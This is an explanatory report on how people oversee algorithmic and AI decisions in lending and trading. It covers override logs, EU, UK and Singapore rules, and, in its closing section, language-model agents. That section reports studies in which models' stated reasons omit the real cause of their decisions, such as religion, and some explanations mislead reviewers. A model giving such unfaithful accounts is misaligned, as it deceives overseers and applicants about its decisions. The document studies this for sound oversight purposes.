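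Profit averaged 13,153 yuan per loan on 18,490 loans from 2024. The researchers estimated that following the AI's recommendations would have earned an average of 12,109 yuan, so the loan officers appear to have raised average profit by about 9%, but lowered profit on about 43% of the loans. On average, the officers lent more than the AI proposed, for longer and at lower interest rates. The AI had recommended refusing 61% of the loans they approved.

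The average gain depends on strong assumptions. It came mainly from larger loans, which are almost bound to look profitable at a lender that nearly always recovers the money it lends. The researchers also assumed that if the lender had followed the AI's refusals, it would have lent the money to others at the average interest rate. The study covers only decisions that ended in a loan, because Chinese privacy law prevents the lender from keeping records of refused applicants.

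Profit also doesn't account for what borrowers lose. When they fall behind, the lender may contact their relatives and business associates to shame them into paying. These methods help explain why the lender recovers so much.

Differences between loans are more informative than the average because errors in the estimated profits are less likely to distort them. Comparing loans is also a way to examine when officers did better than the AI.

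### New information and double counting

One plausible explanation is that overrides help when a reviewer has information missing from the model's inputs, and do harm when the reviewer only reweighs those inputs.

The officers' written comments support the first part. Chen and colleagues found that the officers' contribution to profit was higher by about 0.46% of the amount lent when they noted that a borrower's family would support the business, and by about 0.44% when they recorded an explanation for a lawsuit or odd cash flows. The slider experiment fits this pattern, since discretion helped with companies that had little public information available about them. Lenders also made larger adjustments for customers they had recorded comments about.

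The car-loan experiment supports the second part, because the underwriters used similar facts to the software but combined them less well. Chen and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Liu of another Chinese lender, where loan officers did worse than a machine-learning model because they used fewer facts and paid too much attention to the most striking ones.

Double counting is an especially costly way to reweigh facts. Suppose an applicant to the example lender earns £3,000 a month and uses 40% of her credit limit. Her estimated default risk is 6.3%, and the lender expects to earn about £85 from her loan. The estimate already includes the 0.8 that her credit use adds to her log-odds of default. A reviewer who sees the card debt and adds the same amount again will put her risk at 13%, refuse her and lose the £85. If the reviewer instead learns that she lost her job last week, and this doubles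 her odds of default, her risk is about 11.9%. Refusing her then saves the lender about £190. The two reviewers may feel equally sure of their decision, even though only the second has information that was missing from the estimate.

Chen and colleagues found some evidence that officers count the same information twice. When officers asked for documents that the AI had already processed, such as financial statements, their contribution was lower by about 0.48% of the amount lent. The effect was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for all the other influences together. Officers may also request documents because a case already looks difficult, so a request doesn't prove double counting.

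A reviewer who adjusts a score can avoid double counting only by knowing what the score includes, and nobody can remember 20,000 inputs as easily as two. The lender can help by listing the main inputs beside each case, or by asking reviewers only to report new facts and letting software weigh them. Reviewers can also judge the application without using the score, which prevents double counting but gives up the model's ability to weigh facts consistently. According to Khoei, US car lenders do something close to this, because analysts who receive referred applications cannot see everything behind the software's recommendation.

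Knowing the AI's inputs is not always enough for loan officers to override it well. The Chinese lender's screen tags applicants who have loans elsewhere, information the AI uses well. Even so, the officers' contribution was lower on these loans than on others, by about 1.5% of the amount lent.

Reviewers can also help without new facts about the borrower. In the field experiment by Wang and colleagues, evaluators did so by noticing contradictions in an algorithm's reasons, which suggested that it was unreliable for a particular applicant. Tian Lu, one of the researchers, told ASU News (*Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, 2026) that evaluators who could see the reasons did not disagree with the algorithm much more often than those who could not, but were right more often when they did. They wrongly refused fewer people without approving significantly more who defaulted. The gains came from a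 small number of cases, and evaluators who disagreed too much made decisions worse.

In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang report a similar benefit at an Asian microloan company, where evaluators made better decisions when they had both a large amount of information and the machine's explanations. The combination also reduced gender bias. These results are more encouraging than those of most laboratory experiments on explanations, perhaps because the evaluators did this work for a living and had enough information to question the machine's explanations.

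### Incentives and favouritism

People sometimes have useful information and still make worse decisions because they want something other than a sound loan. At the US car lender, high-risk borrowers needed special approval and paid more interest if the loan exceeded 125% of the car's value. The lender competed with others for each loan, so an underwriter who kept a risky loan just under 125% could offer a lower rate and was more likely to win the business.

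The underwriters' loans just below 125% went to borrowers with weaker credit records than their other loans did. In that range, the software's loans were 8 percentage points less likely than the underwriters' to default within three years, and its profit advantage grew from 2.7 to 7.5 points. The underwriters understood this rule well enough to exploit it, so teaching them more about how the lender made decisions would not have solved the problem.

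The Chinese lender pressed its officers to approve loans by displaying their progress in real time on a large screen in the meeting room. Officers who had fallen behind their colleagues contributed less profit, by about 0.7% of the amount lent. The shortfall was about 1% when the officer and the borrower came from the same place. Officers appeared to favour borrowers from their hometown, and the harm from this outweighed any benefit from private information they had about those borrowers.

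In July 2024 the lender began to give equal weight to how many loans officers approved and how many of those loans defaulted when it evaluated them. Information about family support and business prospects then became more valuable, and the effect of hometown ties was no longer significant. But the effect of falling behind colleagues grew, as did the losses on borrowers with several loans. Chen and colleagues suggest that officers relied less on the AI once their pay depended more on loan quality. If so, a sensible incentive led officers to trust their own judgement in cases where the AI's was better.

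Profitable overrides can also be unfair. About a third of the Chinese loans went to people recommended by existing clients or acquaintances, and these recommendations helped officers choose well. Equally reliable applicants without such connections could not benefit from them. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) cites evidence that most lender overrides are either no better than random or favour already advantaged groups. A lender should therefore compare overrides across groups of applicants even if they raise profits, especially if its staff have discussed their own biases, as Earnest's underwriters allegedly did.

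### Learning from an override log

The example lender could find out whether its reviewers add anything to the score by keeping a log of their overrides. Each entry would contain the score, the reviewer's provisional decision before seeing it, the final decision, the reason, and the source of any new fact. Reviewers would also mark whether they thought the score already included that fact, and a validator who knows the score's inputs would check a sample of their answers. If reviewers prefer to write free text, software can classify it. Chen and colleagues' assistants classified 2,000 comments by hand, and the researchers used those comments to train a language model that classified the rest.

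Repayment records are enough to judge overrides that turned refusals into loans. The lender would otherwise have earned nothing from these applicants, so the overrides are profitable if fewer than 8% default. It should compare their default rate with this break-even rate rather than with the rate on ordinary loans, which even good overrides may exceed. It should also calculate the default rate for each override reason. Suppose 5% of borrowers default when reviewers found income in a second bank account, and 11% when reviewers simply thought the model penalized card debt too heavily. The lender should then keep allowing overrides for missing income and stop allowing them for card debt.

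A lender needs an experiment to evaluate overrides that turned approvals into refusals. Suppose reviewers refuse 30 applicants a day whom the model would have approved. The lender could randomly choose one in five of these refusals and make the loan anyway, which would add six loans a day without refusing anyone at random. It would exclude anyone whom the reviewer suspected of fraud or who clearly could not afford the repayments.

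If these applicants have a true default risk of 10%, each refusal saves the lender £100 on average. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, the lender would need to make about 1,760 loans, which would take nearly 300 days, and then wait for defaults. It would lose about £176,000 on the loans. If the risk were 14%, about 260 loans would be enough. If the reviewers were refusing good customers, the lender would make money from the experiment.

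As with planted errors, one reviewer's overrides are too few to judge reliably. If a reviewer approves 50 people against the model's advice and each has an 8% chance of defaulting, anything from one to eight defaults would be unsurprising. The lender can learn more by pooling results from all reviewers and comparing them by the reason given for the override.

A log can also omit changes that people make before the model produces its final score. Jansen and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Berg and colleagues on loan officers' incentives to manipulate applicants' data to get loans approved. Repeatedly changing an applicant's income until the score passes has the same effect as an override, but the log would show only that the model approved the loan. The lender therefore needs to record every input change, who made it and how many times they recalculated the score.

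## What do the rules require overseers to understand?

Financial rules mostly concern what overseers know, rather than the quality of their decisions, which the example lender's override log would show. Depending on the rule, an overseer needs a "general understanding" of a system, "sufficient knowledge" of it or the "necessary competence" to supervise it. The rules also differ in whom they cover and in whether a regulator can punish a firm for not meeting them.

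### Trading algorithms

The most detailed requirements are for trading. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), often called RTS 6, binds EU investment firms that trade by algorithm. Their compliance staff must have "at least a general understanding" of how the firm's algorithms operate. They must also stay in continuous contact with colleagues who know the algorithms in technical detail, and have access to the kill function or to someone who can use it. The kill function lets the firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders.

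A compliance officer therefore doesn't have to be able to read the code. But the people who manage the algorithms need "sufficient technical knowledge" of the algorithms, the trading strategies, the methods of monitoring and testing, and the firm's legal obligations. Risk and compliance staff must be able to follow up automatic alerts and have enough authority to challenge traders when an algorithm disrupts the market or may be manipulating it. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the regulation covers causal power as well as epistemic access.

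The UK kept the regulation when it left the EU. The UK text, which begins with *Chapter I General organisational requirements*, sets the same standard for compliance staff. The emergency controls are in the FCA Handbook's *Chapter II Resilience of trading systems* (2017), which the FCA last updated in October 2025.

Knight, a US broker, never had to follow these rules, but its failure is a good test of them. A compliance officer with a general understanding of Knight's router would not have known that one server lacked the new code. Asking the technical staff would not have helped, because they did not know either. A kill function would have cancelled the waiting orders, but Knight would still have held the shares it had already bought, and the router would have kept sending orders.

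Other parts of the regulation deal better with such a fault. A firm must have arrangements for shutting an algorithm down, and must limit how many times a strategy can repeat itself. When a strategy reaches the limit, the system must disable it until a designated person turns it back on, so this control works even if nobody understands what has gone wrong.

The regulation sets exact standards for some software tests but not for staff knowledge. Every year, a firm must check that its systems can cope with twice the highest number of messages they handled in the previous six months. The firm must also specify the skills that staff need to manage its algorithms and evaluate those skills regularly, but it chooses how. The wording of this duty does not clearly cover compliance staff, whose knowledge the regulation addresses in separate provisions.

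The regulation also does not mention AI. In February 2026 the EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2026), published a briefing to help national authorities supervise algorithmic trading more consistently. According to Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence ESMA supervisory briefing*, ESMA expects firms to consider AI's influence on their algorithms in their annual self-assessments, although the briefing is not binding. AI makes a "general understanding" harder to define. For an algorithm that follows a few fixed rules, a general understanding might mean knowing how it reacts when prices fall. If the algorithm learns from data, nobody may be able to list its reactions, and a compliance officer may need to know which market conditions the data covered.

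### What the FCA found at ten trading firms

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined how ten firms that trade with their own money had applied the UK rules. At some firms, compliance staff had very good technical knowledge and strongly challenged how the firm developed and used its algorithms. At others, weaker technical knowledge limited their ability to challenge trading behaviour.

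All ten firms had adequate automatic controls on orders before they reached the market, but some compliance staff had little oversight of these controls and understood them poorly. Firms that used other companies' algorithms relied on the vendors' simulation tests, and some lacked a good technical understanding of how the vendors had developed the algorithms. Some firms' self-assessments left out compliance training.

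This is the most direct support from a financial regulator for the claim that overseers need to understand a system, because the FCA observed weak knowledge and weak challenge in the same firms. The evidence is still limited, because the FCA relied on documents and meetings and did not test anyone's knowledge or report whether the better-informed staff had prevented losses. Firms with knowledgeable compliance staff may also have given them more authority, which would by itself make challenge easier.

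The review created no new requirements. The FCA gave each firm individual feedback and asked some for attestations, in which a firm formally confirms that it has made a change or will make it. The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom of information request, reports that the FCA asked two firms for attestations.

### Credit scoring and insurance under the EU AI Act

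The EU AI Act sets requirements for human oversight of high-risk systems. In finance, high-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness and those that assess risk or set prices in life and health insurance. Fraud detection, trading and car insurance are not included. The Act's definition of AI also excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so Earnest's automatic refusal of applicants without a green card would probably fall outside it.

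Article 14 applies to providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems or sell them under their own name. A provider must supply the system in a form that lets overseers "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations". Overseers must also be able to interpret the output, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse a decision, and stop the system safely. Article 26 applies to deployers, the firms that use a system. A deployer must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and support them. A lender that builds and uses its own model has both sets of duties.

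The European Commission's first draft of the Act set a higher standard, requiring overseers to "fully understand" a system's capacities and limitations, according to *What meaningful human oversight of AI should look like*, an article the law firm Pinsent Masons wrote during the Act's negotiation. The final wording is more realistic, because no reviewer could fully understand a model made of hundreds of decision trees, but it doesn't specify which limitations are relevant.

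Suppose a vendor supplies the example lender's scorecard, and the lender's own software fills in missing credit-use figures with 0. The vendor doesn't know about the zeros, so it could describe every limitation of the scorecard without mentioning them. Article 26 partly covers this gap by making deployers responsible for the relevance of any input data they control. The lender would still have to realise that its treatment of missing data is a limitation, and tell its reviewers.

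The provider has to make it possible for the overseer to understand the system, and the deployer has to choose competent people, but neither article requires the overseer to have understood it. Both could comply while a reviewer who forgot the training keeps approving applicants with missing records. Knowing about a problem may not be enough either. When the Commission's researchers warned professionals that relying on a model might lead them to discriminate, the model's recommendations still influenced whom they chose.

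These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act that year and postponed them to 2 December 2027. From then on, a deployer that breaches Article 26 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act also requires deployers to monitor their systems, but banks and insurers can meet that duty by following existing financial rules on internal governance.

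### Boards and senior managers in the UK

UK regulators also set standards for people who never see an individual application. The Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement on model risk, SS1/23, took effect in May 2024 and applies to banks and building societies with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. The regulator expects their boards to understand what the most important models can and cannot do, the limits within which those models should perform acceptably, and the potential effects of poor performance. Directors should know this even if they could not explain how a model calculates a score.

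Like SR 26-2 in the United States, SS1/23 sets out expectations and is not itself a binding rule. Its scope is wider, however, because it tells banks to consider applying the relevant parts to complex rule-based methods that do not count as models.

Under the UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, a regulator can penalise a senior manager personally if the firm breaks a requirement in the area for which the manager is responsible. The regulator must prove that the manager did not take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably have taken to prevent the breach. FCA guidance on its conduct rules lists failing to maintain "an appropriate level of understanding" of delegated work as an example of poor conduct by managers.

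Sterz and colleagues excuse an executive from moral responsibility if the executive did not know that a system was failing. The law is stricter, because a regulator can ask whether the executive should have found out. At Starling, a senior manager could have asked, without knowing how the software matched names, how many sanctions alerts it had raised that month.

It is less clear what level of understanding is appropriate for a model that even its developers cannot interpret. The Bank of England's *FS2/23* (2023) summarises responses to the Bank and the FCA's discussion paper on AI. Respondents said that firms' existing governance structures and the senior managers regime were sufficient to address AI risks. Some firms had an interest in giving that answer because they would have had to follow any new rules.

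In 2026 the Mills Review, which the FCA launched to study AI in retail financial services, left the regime as it was. The law firm A&O Shearman expects the FCA to clarify how the regime applies to autonomous AI (*Report issued by the Mills Review*). In November, the FCA reminded firms using AI agents that the business and its senior managers keep their regulatory obligations, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). Managers therefore cannot blame the software, but the reminder does not specify what they must know about it.

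### Meaningful human involvement

UK data protection law gives people extra rights when software alone makes a significant decision about them, such as refusing a loan. The firm must tell them about the decision, let them put their case and contest the result, and have a person intervene if they ask. Since February 2026, the law has treated a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it.

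Suppose the example lender refers 500 borderline applications a day to reviewers and lets the system decide the rest. Anyone the system refuses without a referral has these rights, but someone refused by a reviewer may not have them if the reviewer's involvement was meaningful. If the involvement didn't have to be meaningful, a lender could avoid the extra duties by paying staff to sign whatever the system proposed.

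The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, has published guidance on what makes a review meaningful. According to a Pinsent Masons summary written before the law changed, reviewers must not apply the system's output automatically. They must weigh up and interpret the recommendation, consider all the input data and other relevant factors, and have the authority to disagree. A reviewer at the Chinese small-business lender whose AI uses over 20,000 variables could not consider all the input data in a half-hour interview.

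The ICO also recommends training reviewers to understand how a system works and to "anticipate when the system may be misleading or wrong and why". This closely matches Ostmann and Dorobantu's claim that overseers need to understand system logic to anticipate situations that call for intervention, but extends it from the people who design oversight to those who review single cases. Experiments on explanations cast doubt on whether general lessons about a model's logic would help reviewers anticipate errors. A warning about a particular weakness, such as how the model treats missing credit use, is more promising.

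The ICO says reviewers should have a healthy level of scepticism and a sense of how often the system could be wrong. The error rate is more useful to teach, since scepticism alone may only make reviewers override the system more often.

Pinsent Masons suggests recording how often reviewers agree with the system. That would expose a reviewer who always agrees, but it is a poor measure of understanding. The example lender's current reviewers override the system in 58 of the 500 borderline cases, and 46 of the final decisions are wrong. A reviewer who overrode 58 cases at random would have the same agreement rate, but about 104 of the final decisions would be wrong.

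EU law gives people similar rights. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's top court, the Court of Justice, ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. A credit agency therefore can't avoid these rights just because someone at the lender formally makes the final decision.

### Examples from the FCA and guidelines from Singapore

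The FCA applies its existing rules to AI instead of writing new ones. Firms also have to keep track of other authorities. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard counted five bodies that had produced relevant material within 18 months, each with its own mandate and legal powers. At the start of 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended that the FCA publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of the year.

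On 19 October the FCA published examples of good practice and areas for improvement, drawn from its supervision, its contact with industry and the AI Lab where firms test their systems. A summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), identifies three main subjects: the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, including vulnerable ones; governance and accountability; and operational resilience. Latham & Watkins advises firms to compare their uses of AI with the examples and be ready to show how they meet the FCA's expectations.

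The FCA also warned about "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*). Most firms in the 2026 survey did rely on vendors' assurances about third-party systems. RTS 6 is firmer, as it keeps a trading firm fully responsible for software it buys and requires the firm to have "sufficient knowledge" and documentation to meet its obligations.

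Examples can show what good oversight looks like more clearly than a word such as "sufficient" can, but a firm whose system resembles none of them has to guess. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, argued that the FCA's findings clarify little about what it expects (Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026)).

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on AI risk management on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including agents, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. MAS had already published a handbook with case studies for firms in March, developed with a consortium that included banks and insurers. MAS guidelines are not legally binding, but MAS can consider a firm's compliance when it assesses how risky the firm is.

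The requirements on oversight and risk management systems take effect on 7 October 2027. Those on capability, and on controls over each stage of a system's life, follow on 7 October 2028. This order is practical because a firm has to find out which systems it uses before it can decide what its staff need to learn. But the firm could have committees and reports in place for a year before it has enough people who understand those systems.

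### The standards side by side

The table compares the EU and UK standards by role. Quotation marks show the operative words of a rule or of official guidance.

| Role | Source of the standard | What the person should know | Legal force | How the firm should check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who manage trading algorithms | RTS 6, EU and UK | "Sufficient technical knowledge" of algorithms, strategies, monitoring and testing | Binding | Regular evaluation of skills; no method given |
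| Compliance staff at trading firms | RTS 6, EU and UK | "At least a general understanding" of how the algorithms operate | Binding | No method given |
| Overseer of credit scoring or of life and health insurance | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Enough to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" | Binding from 2 December 2027 | No method given |
| Reviewer of decisions about individuals | UK data protection law and ICO guidance | How the system works; when and why it may be wrong | The law is binding; the guidance explains it | No method given |
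| Bank director | SS1/23 | Capabilities, limitations and operating range of the most important models | Supervisory expectation | No method given |
| Senior manager | Senior managers regime and FCA guidance | "An appropriate level of understanding" of delegated work | Binding duty; the guidance explains it | No method given; a regulator may judge it after a failure |

Regulators have some reason not to prescribe a test. A single exam could not suit both a trading algorithm and a credit model, and staff could pass by memorising the answers. But without any test, a firm can formally meet its duty by recording who attended a training course.

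A firm can easily set its own test. The example lender could give each reviewer ten old applications, including one with a missing credit-use figure and one with an income far outside the training data, and ask which scores to distrust and why. The test should require reviewers to find the model's mistakes, because people who can predict a model's output well may still be poor at noticing when it is wrong.

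### Whether oversight duties can do harm

Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government, argues that such duties can do more harm than good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee public-sector algorithms. He cites evidence that people generally cannot do what these policies require. They struggle to judge how good an algorithm's advice is and often override it in the wrong cases, and explanations have not reliably helped.

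If that is right, Green argues, requiring human oversight makes faulty systems easier to adopt. An agency can answer objections by pointing to the person who makes the final decision, although that person offers little protection. When the system causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the same person for failing to catch the error. A lender could likewise launch a model with known weaknesses because staff will check the referrals, then discipline a reviewer who had six minutes to find a fault that the validators had missed.

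Green proposes that agencies should have to justify using an algorithm at all, then produce evidence that people can oversee it effectively. The public or its representatives would review both before the agency went ahead. Under a similar rule, the example lender could not count staff review of all 10,000 applications as a safeguard, because the staff would create more errors than they corrected. It could justify having them review only the borderline cases, where their corrections would outnumber their errors.

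The argument is weaker for finance in some respects. In field studies, staff at some lenders improved on a model's recommendations, usually when they had information the model lacked. Green's evidence also mostly concerns people who review individual decisions, so it applies less to a validator who tests a model for weeks or a business owner who pauses it when a data feed breaks.

Some financial regulators share part of his concern. In May 2026, executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, questioned whether keeping a human in the loop is a good way to govern AI. They suggested it matters more that firms retain overall accountability (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*).

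Accountability gives senior managers a reason to pay for testing and automatic limits, and leaves them free to drop reviews that don't work. But firms often hold several people or bodies accountable for AI, so it may be hard to tell who is responsible. Regulators also usually enforce accountability after the damage is done. The FCA fined Starling more than seven years after the fault in the bank's sanctions screening began.

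Regulators justify keeping duties on individual overseers partly by saying that they don't rely on the reviewer alone. The ICO also expects senior leaders, data scientists and business owners to play an active part, Pinsent Masons reports, which should make it harder for a firm to blame whoever handled the case. Like the European Commission and a UK forum of regulators and firms, the ICO thinks the amount of oversight should be "appropriate", so firms need not involve a person in every decision. And a customer who has just lost her job, or whose file contains someone else's debt, needs to be able to tell someone who can change the decision, which holding an executive accountable for the firm's models does not give her.

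Automatic safeguards also need informed people. According to an article published by Mondaq, most of the safeguards financial firms reported in a 2025 industry survey, including alerts, performance monitoring and kill switches, involve some human judgement, although just having a human in the loop will not fix a poorly designed system. Someone has to choose the threshold for an alert and decide what to do when it goes off. The FCA's review of trading firms suggests that people who understand the system are better at questioning such choices.

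Green's objection is weakest against the trading rules, because they are designed to allow for overseers' failures. If a compliance officer misunderstands an algorithm, the limits on order size and repeated trades still apply. The AI Act has only a general requirement that high-risk systems be robust, and neither it nor UK data protection law requires a lender to stop automatic approvals when too many records arrive incomplete. At the example lender, a reviewer who doesn't know about the zeros may be the last safeguard against them, unless the firm adds its own trigger for stopping approvals.

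## Can anyone understand a language-model agent well enough to oversee it?

The example lender's reviewers can learn about the zeros because the scorecard has only two inputs and the software treats every missing figure the same way. An agent is much harder to understand. It runs on a language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives.

Suppose the lender gives an agent the applications it refers because the stated and estimated incomes don't match. The agent reads bank statements, asks applicants for missing documents, corrects the income figure and reruns the scorecard. The scorecard's logic is as clear as before, but the decision now also depends on how the agent arrived at the income figure.

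### What becomes of the three parts of system logic

Nobody can list the agent's inputs in advance, because the agent partly chooses them. *AMLBench* (2026), a set of test cases on money laundering with cryptocurrencies, includes an agent that traces funds from one account to the next. Its decision in round *t* is

aₜ = π(g, D, Hₜ₋₁)

The function π is the language model, g is general guidance on tracing funds, D describes the searches the agent can run, and Hₜ₋₁ is the case history so far. Software runs the searches the model chooses and adds the results to the history, which the model reads in the next round. If the agent looks up a different account in the second round, it reads different records in the third and may reach a different conclusion.

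How the inputs affect the output is no easier to write down, because any sentence in a file might matter. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) searched for sentences that change decisions. They had language models suggest attributes that might influence a decision, then write pairs of applications that differed in only one attribute. On 2,500 invented loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence identified them as members of a minority religion. In tests across lending, hiring and university admissions, English proficiency and formal writing also affected the decisions of some of the seven models.

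A lender can stop a scorecard from using an input by setting its weight to zero. With a language-model agent, the lender can delete a sentence about religion from the application form, but a bank statement may still show a monthly donation to a mosque. Shapley values are also hard to apply to a folder of documents because they need a fixed list of inputs to switch on and off.

An overseer can know only how likely a language model is to give a particular output under given conditions, because the same model can answer the same question differently on another run. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) tested seven commercial models and found that they did not reproduce their own assessments. In one example, Claude Opus 5.5 judged five times in a day whether a study of blood glucose meters met a requirement. In two runs it cited different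 studies from the same document and reached opposite answers, and in the other three it answered that it could not tell. An agent that reads a long file of bank statements could be inconsistent in the same way.

*LLM Output Drift* (2025) tested consistency on financial tasks. With the randomness setting at zero, two small models were perfectly consistent, but the much larger GPT-OSS-120B scored only 12.5%. This score would overstate the problem for a bank if the answers differed only in wording. But if an agent would approve a certain applicant in 80% of runs, two people with that same file would get different decisions 32% of the time. Running each case five times and following the majority would reduce this to about 11%, at five times the cost.

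Randomness also weakens counterfactual explanations. Staff can run an altered application through a scorecard once to see whether the change reverses the decision. With an agent, they would have to run both the original and the altered application many times to separate the effect of the change from chance.

### Agents in use in 2026

Few UK firms let agents trade, make payments or approve customer outcomes. Some of the best-documented uses are in Singapore. In July 2026 Singapore's financial regulator, MAS, and a group of financial and technology firms published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), a framework for checking an agent's actions just before they take effect.

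Firms have applied it to three kinds of work, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*. In payments and treasury operations, agents carry out routine transactions within a mandate that people have set. These are the only agents that move money without a person approving each step. In wealth management, agents review documents and write structured assessments to support compliance reviews. Other agents draft material for staff who deal with clients. The examples come from Mastercard, Visa, Ant International, Circle, Manulife, and OCBC with Bank of Singapore, according to Fintech News Singapore.

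Some firms also give access to agents that they did not choose. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) describes two US investment platforms, Robinhood and Public, where customers can connect their own agents. The customer sets criteria, and the agent trades by itself. Robinhood's customers can also let an agent spend on a credit card.

An overseer at such a platform may not know which model an agent uses. MAS's managing director, Chia Der Jiun, said in November that a bank cannot tell whether an agent has the customer's full authority or is keeping to its instructions (Goh (2026), in *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details*). MAS therefore plans a "know your agent" protocol so that the bank can learn whom an agent represents, what it may do, where it comes from and how reliable it is. Much of this information is closer to what a bank checks about a new customer, and none of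 it covers the system's logic.

### Tests on lending and money laundering

In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models treat mortgage applicants differently based on where they live. They took 8,373 applications that real US lenders had refused, all from neighbourhoods with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. They gave four small open models each application twice, once unchanged and once with the neighbourhood's figures replaced by those of a mostly White neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area. The two neighbourhoods had similar incomes relative to that area, and everything about the applicant stayed the same.

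Three of the four models refused the minority-neighbourhood version significantly more often. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of applications with the original neighbourhood and 34.0% with the White one. A version of that model with extra training in finance had a 13-point gap there.

The fourth model, Mistral-7B, refused the two versions almost equally often, but when it refused both, it usually gave more reasons for the minority-neighbourhood version. The difference was significant in 12 of the 15 combinations of state and group. A compliance officer who compared only approval rates would have passed this model, even though its refusals could leave some applicants with a longer list of problems to fix.

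The researchers also instructed the models to be fair, in one case telling them that the neighbourhood's demographics must not influence the decision or the reasons. These instructions did not consistently reduce the gaps and sometimes widened them, so an overseer cannot assume that an instruction will have its intended effect.

The prompt stated the percentage of minority residents. A lender could leave that out, but an agent that reads the whole application would still see the address. The four models are also much smaller than the best current ones. Arcuschin and colleagues found a smaller effect in a stronger model, and it favoured minority applicants. An overseer who expected language models to repeat the prejudices of human lenders would have looked for bias in the wrong direction.

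A lender can run paired tests like these on its own agent without understanding the model. Suppose adding a certain sentence changes 10% of decisions, some to approvals and some to denials, and raises approvals by 3.7 percentage points overall. The example lender would need about 570 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise.

Language models have also performed poorly at sorting money-laundering alerts on their own. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) compared how well different systems chose which alerts to escalate, using the F1 score, which is high only if a system catches most suspicious cases and raises few false alarms. A language model by itself scored 0.41, below the classical machine-learning models, while a neural network designed for data about connections scored 0.56. A language model with retrieved evidence and checks on its answers scored 0.62. The evidence and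 checks made more difference than the model's own reasoning, and staff can inspect them much more easily.

### Whether a model's stated reasons explain its decisions

Unlike a scorecard, a language model can write out reasons for its decision. If those reasons were accurate, a reviewer might not need to know anything else about the model's logic.

A language model's explanations of its decisions are sometimes seriously incomplete. In one pair of applications from Arcuschin and colleagues' study, a sentence about religion turned a refusal into an approval. The model called the applicant's debts too serious in one answer and said in the other that good creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. Neither answer cited religion. Across all the pairs in which this sentence changed the decision, only 12.4% of responses cited religion as a factor. A reviewer who read only one of these answers would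 probably have found it reasonable.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, give the best evidence for stated reasons. They argue that a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do in similar cases. They asked 18 models to make predictions about people, such as whether a person earned over $50,000, and to explain their answers. Other language models then guessed what each model would answer about a slightly different person, with and without the explanation. The researchers measured the improvement as

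(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 85%, they remove 5 of every 20 errors, so the score is 25%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations were also more useful than those from other models that had given the same answer, even stronger ones. This suggests that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack.

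However, between 5% and 15% of explanations misled every model that tried to use them. For leading models the rate was around 7%, which would mean 35 misleading explanations a day across the example lender's 500 borderline cases. These look like the other explanations, so a reviewer can't tell which ones to ignore. The guessers were also language models rather than people. In the apartment experiments, being able to predict a model's output did not help people notice its mistakes.

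A lender might instead use a language model to explain decisions that ordinary rules have made. Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, tested 20 models on this task. In one case, US public housing rules barred a family both because its assets exceeded the limit and because it owned a suitable home. The model's explanation was true but mentioned only the assets, so a family that acted on it would be refused again.

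When a refusal had several reasons, the strongest commercial models cited enough of them to make a successful change possible in 92% to 99% of cases, while the weakest model did so in only 23%. Even the stronger models often failed when four or more independent reasons applied. Asking for every rule helped most of the open models. Arunkumar recommends building the explanation from the decision rules, which works because the rules are exact, but an agent that has weighed up a folder of documents leaves no such rules.

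Good writing makes these faults harder to notice. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), an audit of credit-score explanations, warns that fluent reasons with no basis in the data can be more persuasive than the correct ones. A model's visible reasoning is also becoming less reliable evidence of how it reached its answer.

Stated reasons are still useful as claims to check. If the example lender's agent writes that it raised an applicant's income figure because of a salary in a second account, a reviewer can check that account's statement for the applicant's name and the salary payments. This shows whether the correction is right, even if the agent made it for some other reason.

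### Controlling actions instead

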